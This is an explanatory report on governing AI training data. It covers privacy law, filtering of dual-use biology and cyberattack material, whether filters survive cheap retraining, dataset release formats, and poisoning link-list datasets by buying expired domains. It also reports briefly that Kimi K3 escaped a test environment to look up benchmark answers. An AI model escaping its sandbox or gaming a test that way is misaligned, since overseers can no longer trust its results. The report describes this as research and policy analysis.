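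European authorities have been more accommodating than this suggests. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they pass the test case by case. It counted the fact that data was public as one factor in what people could expect, and suggested safeguards such as leaving out sensitive sources, respecting robots.txt and letting people object. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of its adult users. But Meta could notify its users and offer them an objection form, whereas someone scraping the whole web usually can't contact the people in the data.

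Legitimate interests are not enough to justify publishing special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The publisher also needs another ground, such as explicit consent or the person having "manifestly" made the information public. Someone who mentions a disability in a CV they post themselves may have done so, but the child in the hospital bed had not. Hong and colleagues go too far in describing every unblurred face as biometric data, because the GDPR counts photographs as biometric data only when someone processes them with technology that can identify people.

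In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to say explicitly that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The proposal would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if developers had tried to keep it out and removed what they found. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve it, so publishers should check whether it has become law, and in what form, before relying on it. Even as proposed, it would not exempt scraped data from the GDPR.

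The GDPR also requires publishers to tell people whose data they hold, though a public notice can be enough when contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. LAION has posted such a notice, with an email address for removal requests. The duty to delete data is harder to meet, because a publisher controls only its own copy. Someone who wanted their CV removed from every copy of CommonPool would have to write to everyone who had downloaded it, and there is no list of them. Publishing only the code that rebuilds the dataset avoids distributing those copies, but each user who runs it collects the same personal data again.

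## Filtering dual-use technical content

Software can find many email addresses and passport numbers by their format, but text that could help someone cause mass harm has no distinctive format. Most of it is ordinary scientific writing, such as journal articles, lecture notes and answers on student forums. A publisher who wants to remove it must first decide which topics count as dangerous, and experts have not agreed on which do.

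### Why this material is hard to define

Virology textbooks are legal to own, so dataset publishers have no legal list of material to delete. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that weapons development and beneficial biology often need the same materials and technology. They add that AI developers and policymakers have not clearly and consistently defined which abilities of AI models create the most risk.

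The same information can protect or harm people, depending on how they use it. Drug developers collect data on toxic molecules to avoid them. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers made a drug-discovery model seek out toxic molecules instead, and within hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidate poisons. Deleting toxicity data would hinder that kind of search, but also make it harder to develop safe medicines.

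The danger of a text also depends on what else keeps its reader from causing harm. In a randomised trial of 153 people that Chan and colleagues cite, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' performance on virology-related laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. If practical skill is the main obstacle, removing text from a dataset achieves less than its advocates hope. But the laboratory trial is weak evidence that skill is the main obstacle. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioTIER* that many participants in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow, which made any real difference hard to detect.

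### Public papers and new measurements

A virology paper copied from the open web into a dataset is already public, and it stays public if the dataset's publisher deletes the copy. At most, deleting the copy can stop models from learning the paper's contents by default.

By contrast, new experimental data, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus, exist only on a laboratory's own computers until it releases them. Withholding them can keep them from other people, at least until another laboratory repeats the work, and releasing them is irreversible. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose rules only for newly created data. They argue that controlling new data could be especially effective because biological data are expensive and take expertise to produce, while computing power and AI code are widely available.

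Sorted collections of public papers fall somewhere between the two. WMDP-Bio is a set of test questions on biology related to weapons, and its makers also collected 24,453 biomedical papers on the same topics. Although the papers come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, researchers have to apply for access to the collection. Anyone could find the papers one at a time, but choosing them took expert work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. A dataset publisher who filters out dangerous documents and then posts them in a separate file "for transparency" would give away the same kind of work.

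### Five levels for pathogen data

At a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI contribute to biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues followed up in February 2026 with five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from them. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

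| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with access logs, download limits and checks for unusual activity |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
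| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and severity in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, with work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening, with the strictest identity checks and monitoring |

Each level keeps most of the controls of the level below it. In the secure environments of levels 3 and 4, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. English health researchers already work this way with patient records in OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model inside such an environment is much harder, because the operator needs a lot of secure computing power and may have to stop the finished model from leaving. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories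 can comply.

One proposal would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules for sharing pathogen data, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Restrictions would lapse for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing helps doctors and vaccine makers most then.

Bloomfield and colleagues place plain genetic sequences at level 1 and experimental measurements higher because they assume that a model needs measurements to learn what a virus does, and that sequences alone reveal much less. This assumption may turn out to be wrong. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and reproduce. If larger models get much better at this, the levels would need redrawing, and strict control of the measurements would protect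 less than it seems to.

The definitions of levels 1 to 4 also need more precise wording. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", because people apply such a vague standard inconsistently, but their own definitions use almost the same phrase. They expect the board to turn the levels into precise lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those lists exist, two careful scientists could put the same dataset at different levels.

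### BioTIER's three sets of topics

Web datasets are mostly text, and the Biosecurity Data Levels offer little guidance on it. BioTIER, which the nonprofit SecureBio published in July 2026, is more relevant. Marshall and colleagues designed it to test whether chatbots refuse the right questions, but they sorted its topics partly to decide what should stay out of training data.

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** covers a very small group of topics with the highest risk, such as acquiring dangerous pathogens or evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Marshall and colleagues want developers to leave this material out of training data and want models to refuse questions about it from general users.
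- **Biomedical DURC** takes its name from "dual-use research of concern". It covers methods that working scientists need but that others could misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. Models could discuss these with verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** covers harmless biology, including basic or widely known facts about dangerous subjects. Models should always answer.

The test has 542 questions, with 249 in the first set, 149 in the second and 144 in the third. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them, and every question had to pass three rounds of review. The writers varied the tone, length and directness so that a model could not pass by refusing whenever it saw a word like "dangerous". An encyclopaedia article on the history of smallpox would presumably belong to the third set, despite its many alarming words.

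BioTIER covers more than the Biosecurity Data Levels, since it includes bacteria, toxins, fungi and practical know-how as well as viruses. It is less useful to publishers of open datasets. The middle set relies on a company that can check who is asking, which these publishers cannot do. They must either include the material for everyone or leave it out for everyone, and BioTIER gives no clear guidance on which is better. They also cannot filter billions of documents with 542 questions, and would need a classifier trained on many examples from each set.

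### How Deep Ignorance filtered a web dataset

The most detailed public test of this kind of filtering came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of language models from scratch that differed only in what had been removed from their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a public dataset of English web pages, and the last 50 billion contained more science and more examples of instructions and answers.

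They filtered for proxy knowledge, their term for biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. This let them publish most of their methods. The filter had two stages.

1. **A list of words.** A language model read 15,231 of the WMDP papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. A simple program then searched every document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data.
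2. **A classifier.** A small language model read each document that contained two or more of the terms, and scored how likely it was to contain proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had trained it on 198,184 examples, including papers that they had rewritten as lectures, exams and news articles so that it would recognise the subject outside journals.

The first stage takes little computing because it only looks up words, and about 92% of documents needed no further processing. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

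The names of the two main versions of the filter are a little misleading, because both treated the first part of the training data the same way. They deleted every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of that part, or about 35 million of 410 million documents. On the last part, the "strong" filter again used the word list alone and deleted 9.36% of documents, while the "weak" filter also used the classifier and deleted 4.96%.

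Most of those documents were probably harmless. In a test where about a third of the documents were on the target topics, the word list caught 98% of them, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those topics. Such documents are far rarer on the web, so the share of correct flags there must be much lower. Most of Amazon's matches for abuse images were false for the same reason.

The classifier also made strange mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues had set it to delete any document it gave at least a 1% chance of being on target, and it removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. With a 50% cut-off, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94% of the first part and 2.02% of the last.

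Losing the oil report hardly matters, but the filter also deleted a study of patients with hepatitis B and a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, and doctors would want a medical model to be trained on both. The filter may also have missed relevant text in other languages, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier only on English.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

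O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice test before using it on the models. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models also answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question text. The researchers removed those questions, leaving 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model scores each answer separately, so it can't compare them for clues.

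| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy knowledge, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored better than chance on the ordinary multiple-choice test, perhaps because some questions still contained clues, but about at chance on the harder version. Their general ability hardly changed, although filtering had removed millions of harmless documents from their training data.

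Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions did not explain why the filtered models scored lower on proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra practice with unrelated multiple-choice questions, and both models' proxy knowledge scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

The general tests are less reassuring about biology. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped with what they were trying to remove. This was reasonable, but the measure therefore cannot show how much useful virology the filtered models lost.

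### Retraining the filtered models

Users can train an open-weight model further, so the effect of filtering also has to last through that training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the way a model processes dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking worked well at first, but its protection disappeared quickly when the model was retrained, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. Retraining on the same text did not restore the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the methods applied after training.

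Removing pictures of children from the training data of image generators had a much less lasting effect than removing scientific content from the training data of language models, probably because a model can learn to draw a new kind of object from a few examples, whereas scientific knowledge consists of many separate facts.

Still, 10,000 steps of retraining is not a large obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, because selecting the WMDP papers took expert work and selecting truly dangerous material would take more. If both are right, filtering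 protects mainly against people who don't have a well-chosen collection of documents, and it would protect less if somebody published one.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering affects what a model remembers much more than what it can understand. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but with it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Many current models can search the web and read what they find, so a user may not need the model to remember the filtered material.

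This weakness matters less if the user could have found and understood the same page alone. EleutherAI's blog post about the research, *Deep Ignorance*, also describes a use for it. A company that runs its own service could train a model without the sensitive material, then let it consult a separate library of that material when a trusted scientist is asking. Nobody could enforce that restriction on a model that people run themselves.

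Circuit breaking helped even when the prompt contained the answer, because it disrupted the model. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, but no model withstood someone who both retrained it and supplied the information in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, and so better at guessing.

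The experiment is also limited because it measured answers to exam questions, which is far from measuring the ability to carry out a laboratory project. Its models were small and weak as well. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has nearly three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many.

Filtering also does not suppress every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or obliging without knowing any particular fact. This hypothesis would explain why filtering gave such different results for biology and toxicity.

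### What the researchers released

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtering code and the unfiltered training data. They withheld "our dataset of filtered pretraining data", citing an abundance of caution. That phrase could mean the documents the filter removed or the ones it kept, but the difference matters little because anyone with the original data and one of these sets can work out the other. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face lists neither.

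The paper includes 100 randomly chosen terms from the 6,178 in the filter, the instructions the researchers gave the language model to produce the list, and twelve of the removed documents. These are enough for an outsider to see that the filter makes mistakes, but not to measure how often. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the error rate on the real training data either, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

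Because the code and the original data are public, a competent group could probably recreate something close to the removed set. That risk was acceptable with proxy knowledge. A publisher who filters out actually dangerous text should be more careful, and in particular should not release both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a dataset.

Companies have disclosed much less. Several say that they filter training data for safety, but EleutherAI found none that described its method, how much data it removed or what effect the filtering had. Readers of their reports therefore cannot judge how thorough the filtering was.

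### Larger models

So far, evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger language models. This matters because larger models learn more from the same data, so a safeguard that works on a small model could fail on a large one. Maiwald and colleagues report that Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as the models grew. Another group found the same trend in models of up to five billion parameters.

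This makes sense if a larger model gets better at a subject mainly by learning more from documents about it. Without those documents, it would gain less from its extra size, and the gap between it and an unfiltered model would widen. But these models are small by current standards, and nobody has published the same comparison for models a thousand times larger.

### Models of proteins and genomes

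Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. They treat a protein or a stretch of DNA as a string of letters and learn to predict missing ones, which makes them useful for designing medicines. They are small compared with chatbots, and their makers usually publish the parameters. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the biological AI tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source.

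As a precaution, Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions made both models worse at tasks involving viruses, but later work on Evo 2 showed that further training could improve some of the weakened abilities.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a more controlled test, run partly by the AI Security Institute. They trained copies of the protein model ESM-2 in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They then tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effect of a mutation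 and work out which distant parts of the protein touch.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins in all three tests, at least at the larger sizes, and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as it had in language models. When predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved with size only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

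However, further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but retraining the largest still cost at most about $80. The retrained models became slightly worse at other proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone from retraining them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but that its effect does not last.

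The protein results differ from Rathi and Radford's on one point. Larger protein models needed a larger share of the original training effort to recover, and Rathi and Radford did not find this in language models. If the protein result holds for much bigger models, undoing a filter might eventually become expensive, but it now costs $80.

O'Brien and colleagues rely on the data being scarce, but the data are also easier to get here, because the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues removed came from a public database. The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would not change that, because it covers only new data. It is most justified for experimental measurements that no laboratory has published yet.

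### Attack material in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its newest open-weight model, announced on 23 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to worries that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking. In August, the earlier Kimi K3 had drawn attention by escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

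Moonshot trained one version with the material and one without, and gave both its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version without it, which Moonshot released, solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

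The cuts may have done little partly because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much further training. If Moonshot removed the attack material only from this later stage, the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data before training began.

Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology. Fixing a software flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, so a model that learns to repair software learns much of what an attacker needs. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, hacking is closer to a general skill than to a set of facts in a few documents. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this is only a guess, because Moonshot compared just two versions and has not said how much material it removed.

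Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep the release from advancing what freely available models can do. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solves 85.7% of the same tasks, so the cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it. The cuts do little to hinder attackers, who can also download the DeepSeek model for free.

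## Choosing how much of a dataset to release

No filter catches everything, so a publisher has to choose a form of release assuming that some harmful material remains. The options range from releasing every file to publishing only a description a few pages long. They differ in whether outsiders can audit the data, train a model on it, check whether it contains their own photos or code, or pass it on, and in whether the publisher can later withdraw access.

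### Full copies

The Stack, the source code dataset used to train StarCoder, is now available in full. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, version 3 holds 113.7 terabytes of code in 770 programming languages, from 224 million repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The full version is raw data for teams that want to apply their own filters, and Hugging Face also offers a smaller version cleaned for training. Anyone may use either version commercially if they credit the source and follow the original projects' licences.

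Outsiders with a full copy can train on exactly the same files, run any scanner over them, search them for their own code and pass them on. According to the Hugging Face page for the training version, each row holds the code of a whole project, so a copy doesn't depend on any other site. Developers can ask Hugging Face to remove their code, which it does in a later release, but copies downloaded earlier still contain it. Developers often leave passwords in code, so people who download the raw version probably get some that still work.

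In August 2023 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American nonprofit, released Dolma, a text dataset of three trillion tokens, in full under its own licence. The licence asked users to say who they were and what they planned to do, and restricted some uses. In April 2024 AI2 switched Dolma to a standard open licence that requires only credit. A publisher can loosen a licence like this at any time, but can't tighten it for people who already hold the data under the looser one.

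Full copies of images are less common, because publishers seldom have the right to distribute other people's pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids this problem by using pictures that its creators understood to be in the public domain. They also host the files themselves, which keeps the dataset stable and spares public institutions from having to serve the same pictures to every new user. *MONET* also has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, on the grounds that all its sources allowed commercial use. That argument is weaker for pictures collected through LAION's list, because LAION's licence covers only its table of links and captions. Neither approach establishes whether the people in the pictures agreed to be included.

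### How link lists decay

A publisher of a link list never handles the pictures, but full copies still circulate. LAION's *Questions, answered* says that other people must have used LAION's tools to rebuild any version that contains images.

The share of dead links depends on which links people test and when. In 2023 *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* reported that about 10% of the LAION-5B links its researchers tried were dead. Thiel reported 30% the same year, but he started with the pictures that LAION's classifier rated most unsafe, and websites probably take those down sooner.

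Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) made a larger and more recent measurement in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By early April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million links from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool, and 76.1% still returned a file. Among the failures they itemise, websites refused 24.0 million requests, 23.6 million files were missing and 10.9 million links had domain names that no longer worked. Some of the refused pictures may still open in an ordinary browser, so a failed link doesn't always mean the picture has gone.

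Oh and colleagues got usable images from only 39.6% of the links, but link decay caused only part of the loss. Most of the rest occurred because they excluded images less than 256 pixels on the shorter side.

### How someone could tamper with a link list

A link list stores each picture's address and caption but not the picture, which can change later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply someone could exploit this. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and serve new files from the old addresses. People who download the dataset afterwards get the buyer's pictures under the original captions.

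The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, found the ones for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% (about 40,000) of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired on the day it came out, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

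Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset to see whether people still downloaded these old lists. They logged the requests and answered every one with "not found". Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with.

They also tested tampering on their own computers by replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images and training a CLIP model on the result. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second version of the attack made Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

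"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found no evidence that anyone had actually poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains and replacing the images they hosted. About 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed within months of its release, but none of the few thousand domains sampled in the study looked malicious.

Tampering could also undo the cleaning of a dataset. Someone who bought an expired domain that the list links to could serve abuse images from it, and everyone who used the list later would download illegal files that were never in the original. An audit of a link list is therefore reliable only for the files the auditor received.

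### What stored hashes fix

Carlini and colleagues' proposed solution is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image alongside its link. The download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. The publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the most widely used download program.

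The check discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, because websites often resize or recompress images. The check would have discarded 62% of the images that still downloaded, to stop an attack that nobody had seen in practice. Perceptual hashes would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

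Hashes also protect only people who check them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but nearly all the download scripts for those datasets didn't check them.

Re-LAION-5B relies on hashes that LAION computed in early 2023 with MD5, an old hash function. Attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash. But to replace a picture already on the list, they would need a new file that matches an existing hash, and no practical way to make one is known. Users who check their downloads against the hashes should therefore get only files that LAION had already compared with the child protection organisations' lists.

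Full copies avoid these problems after release, but someone can still tamper with a web page just before the publisher copies it. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the site takes its twice-monthly snapshots in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot if nothing stopped the attacker, though Wikipedia would probably block someone making that many edits. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until editors had had time to correct it.

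### Identifiers in place of files

The Stack v2, the version before the current one, contains identifiers for code files but not the files themselves. The code is in Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive that the French research institute INRIA started. Each identifier is a hash of the file's contents, so it can only match one file, unlike a web address, which can start leading to a different picture. Users can check the file they received by hashing it again.

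The archive also makes it possible to control bulk copying. Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* require anyone who wants to download the dataset in bulk to have an agreement with Software Heritage and INRIA, and anyone who trains a model on it to follow the archive's principles for language models. Under Software Heritage's *Terms of use for bulk access*, people who move a large part of the archive elsewhere remain bound by the same obligations.

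An outsider can look up and audit a single file without a special agreement. If the archive stops serving a file, its identifier becomes useless to anyone who hasn't downloaded the file. But someone with a bulk copy still has the file, and the archive depends on them to keep their promises.

### A recipe for rebuilding the data

A publisher can also release instructions for assembling a dataset from other public ones. *Apertus 1.5* describes the data for the second generation of the Swiss language models this way. A public spreadsheet lists each dataset's exact version and licence, and the code that prepared the data is also public. Users get third-party data from its original providers, and the team publishes the datasets it built itself.

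An outsider could in principle repeat the whole training run, but few could afford to, because the continued training for this release took about two million hours of graphics processor time, on top of the training of the first Apertus models. Checking which datasets went into the models costs almost nothing. If somebody finds abuse images in a public dataset, anyone can look up whether Apertus used that dataset, and which version.

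Recipes are easy to get wrong, even for the people who write them. The Apertus team scrapped its first attempt at the opening stage of training the smaller model, partly because the text mixture was missing the English web pages, maths and code. The files were spread over team members' personal directories with no complete list, so the program that started the run found only some of them.

Rebuilding a dataset can also cause trouble for other people. Many of the image datasets in the recipe are lists of links, and a few of the links led to sites on security blacklists. Requests to these sites set off alarms at the national supercomputing centre, and repeated attempts led internet providers to blacklist an address shared by the centre's other users. The team paused the downloads and built a system to check every destination against current lists of dangerous sites. In its first full run, the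 system blocked fewer than one download in 10,000.

This system protects the network, and the team states that it is not a thorough scan for sexual or violent images. For pictures and audio, the team otherwise kept whatever filtering the original publishers had done, so anyone who follows the recipe also inherits the publishers' mistakes.

Nobody can recall a recipe for rebuilding a dataset once people have it, but the recipe stops working for new users if a provider withdraws one of the source datasets. A recipe that needed LAION-5B would have failed for more than eight months, from when LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 until it published the corrected version.

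### Re-LAION-5B's gate and its licence

A publisher can require people to identify themselves or accept terms before they download a dataset in any of these forms. For the first version of The Stack, users could download 6.4 terabytes of processed code after accepting the terms, while the project's stewards kept the original 102 terabytes private, according to The Turing Way's *bigcode casestudy*.

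LAION restricts access to Re-LAION-5B, which is a list of links. It asks people for their affiliation and for their consent to using, for research purposes, data that might include explicit and disturbing content. To get the safer English part from LAION's page, visitors have to log in, agree to share their contact information and accept the conditions. That part was downloaded 1,781 times in one month.

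But LAION released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives every recipient a permanent and irrevocable right to copy and redistribute it if they include the licence and keep its notices. Anyone who passes the gate can therefore lawfully post the whole list on an ungated site, where others can get it without giving LAION any information or agreeing to anything. As with the original dataset, LAION's advice against industrial use isn't binding.

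A lawyer could argue that anyone who accepts the gate's conditions enters a separate contract limiting them to research. Even if a court agreed, the contract would not bind the next person to receive the list. LAION evidently wanted researchers to use the data freely, and the licence serves that purpose well, but it also makes the gate a poor way to control who has the data.

The gate is more useful as a way to contact people who download the data. When LAION withdrew the original dataset, it could only appeal to users through its website. With a record of who downloaded Re-LAION-5B, it could write to them directly if another harmful link turned up. The Apertus team already uses the gate on its models to send updates to their users. These messages would not reach people who got a copy from someone else.

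### How owners enforce gates

On Hugging Face, the owner of a gated dataset can approve requests by hand or let the site approve them automatically. *SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of AI-generated videos for testing deepfake detectors, uses automatic approval, so anyone who accepts the terms gets access. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that people can often get past a gate on a model by agreeing to share their username and email address. Such a gate keeps out people who refuse the terms but does little to stop someone who accepts them dishonestly.

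According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a dataset owner can reject any user at any time, even one the site approved automatically, and a rejected user can't ask again. The owner can also download a list of the people with access. Rejection stops further downloads but doesn't delete anything from the user's computer. A rejected user could probably open a second account with another email address. There is little public evidence of how often owners reject users.

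Gated access can also depend on promises that nobody can check. BigCode's *Terms of Use for The Stack* required users of the first version to agree to replace their copy whenever the maintainers removed people's code. This was a sensible requirement, since removals couldn't otherwise reach copies already in use, but the maintainers couldn't see users' computers and had to trust them to comply.

Hugging Face has disabled redistributed copies of a dataset in at least two cases, though because of their content and not because anyone had bypassed access controls. One was a copy of the original LAION-5B that another user had uploaded. Its page now shows a notice titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which cites the site's content policy and directs visitors to the corrected version. A second copy has a similar notice. A host can disable copies only on its own servers.

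Access controls can be stricter, as they are for dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database of people's genetic and health data. A researcher applies through an institution, which must also sign the access agreement, and a committee checks that the proposed research fits what participants consented to. Researchers must report on their work to keep their access, and they may not pass the data on.

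In 2009 researchers at Yale broke these rules by publishing results from dbGaP data before an embargo ended, so they retracted their paper from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* soon after it appeared. In April 2025 NIH cut off institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases. It could do this because it knew each user's institution.

Even NIH can't see whether a user has kept a copy, so it relies on institutions not wanting to lose future access. An anonymous Hugging Face user has much less to lose. A dataset publisher could copy NIH's approach by accepting only institutions that sign an agreement, but it would need staff to read applications and would shut out independent auditors such as Russo, the developer who found the abuse images in NudeNet.

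### Searching without downloading

Some publishers let people query a dataset without giving them a copy. Infini-gram, a search engine from the University of Washington and AI2, can count how often any phrase appears in trillions of words. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

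AI2 built OLMoTrace on the same method in 2025. It takes an answer from one of AI2's language models, finds long passages that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents they came from. AI2 publishes its training data, but a company that keeps its data private could offer the same tool. People could then check for their own writing without the company releasing the rest of the data.

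A search tool can reveal more of a dataset than its publisher intends. If it reports how often a phrase appears, a patient user can rebuild a whole passage by starting from a few known words and testing possible next words. A stalker can also search for a name as easily as the person named can, which was the problem with LAION's search page. A publisher can limit the number of searches, block searches for personal data or hide rare results, but each of these makes auditing harder.

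Data Portraits, a 2023 tool from Johns Hopkins University, reveals much less because it only tests whether a given text was in the dataset. It stores a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each passage in the dataset, several hash functions each pick one position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To test a new passage, the program uses the same functions to pick positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the passage was not in the dataset. If all are 1, it probably was, although other passages may have set those bits by chance.

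The chance of such a false match is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k, where *n* is the number of stored passages, *m* the number of bits and *k* the number of hash functions. With ten bits for each passage and seven hash functions, the chance is about 0.8%. The filter is about 3% of the size of the original data, so a publisher could even distribute it. Users can't read passages out of it, but they could test guesses against it. If it stored strings as short as phone numbers, for example, someone could try every possible number. Storing only long passages makes guessing impractical.

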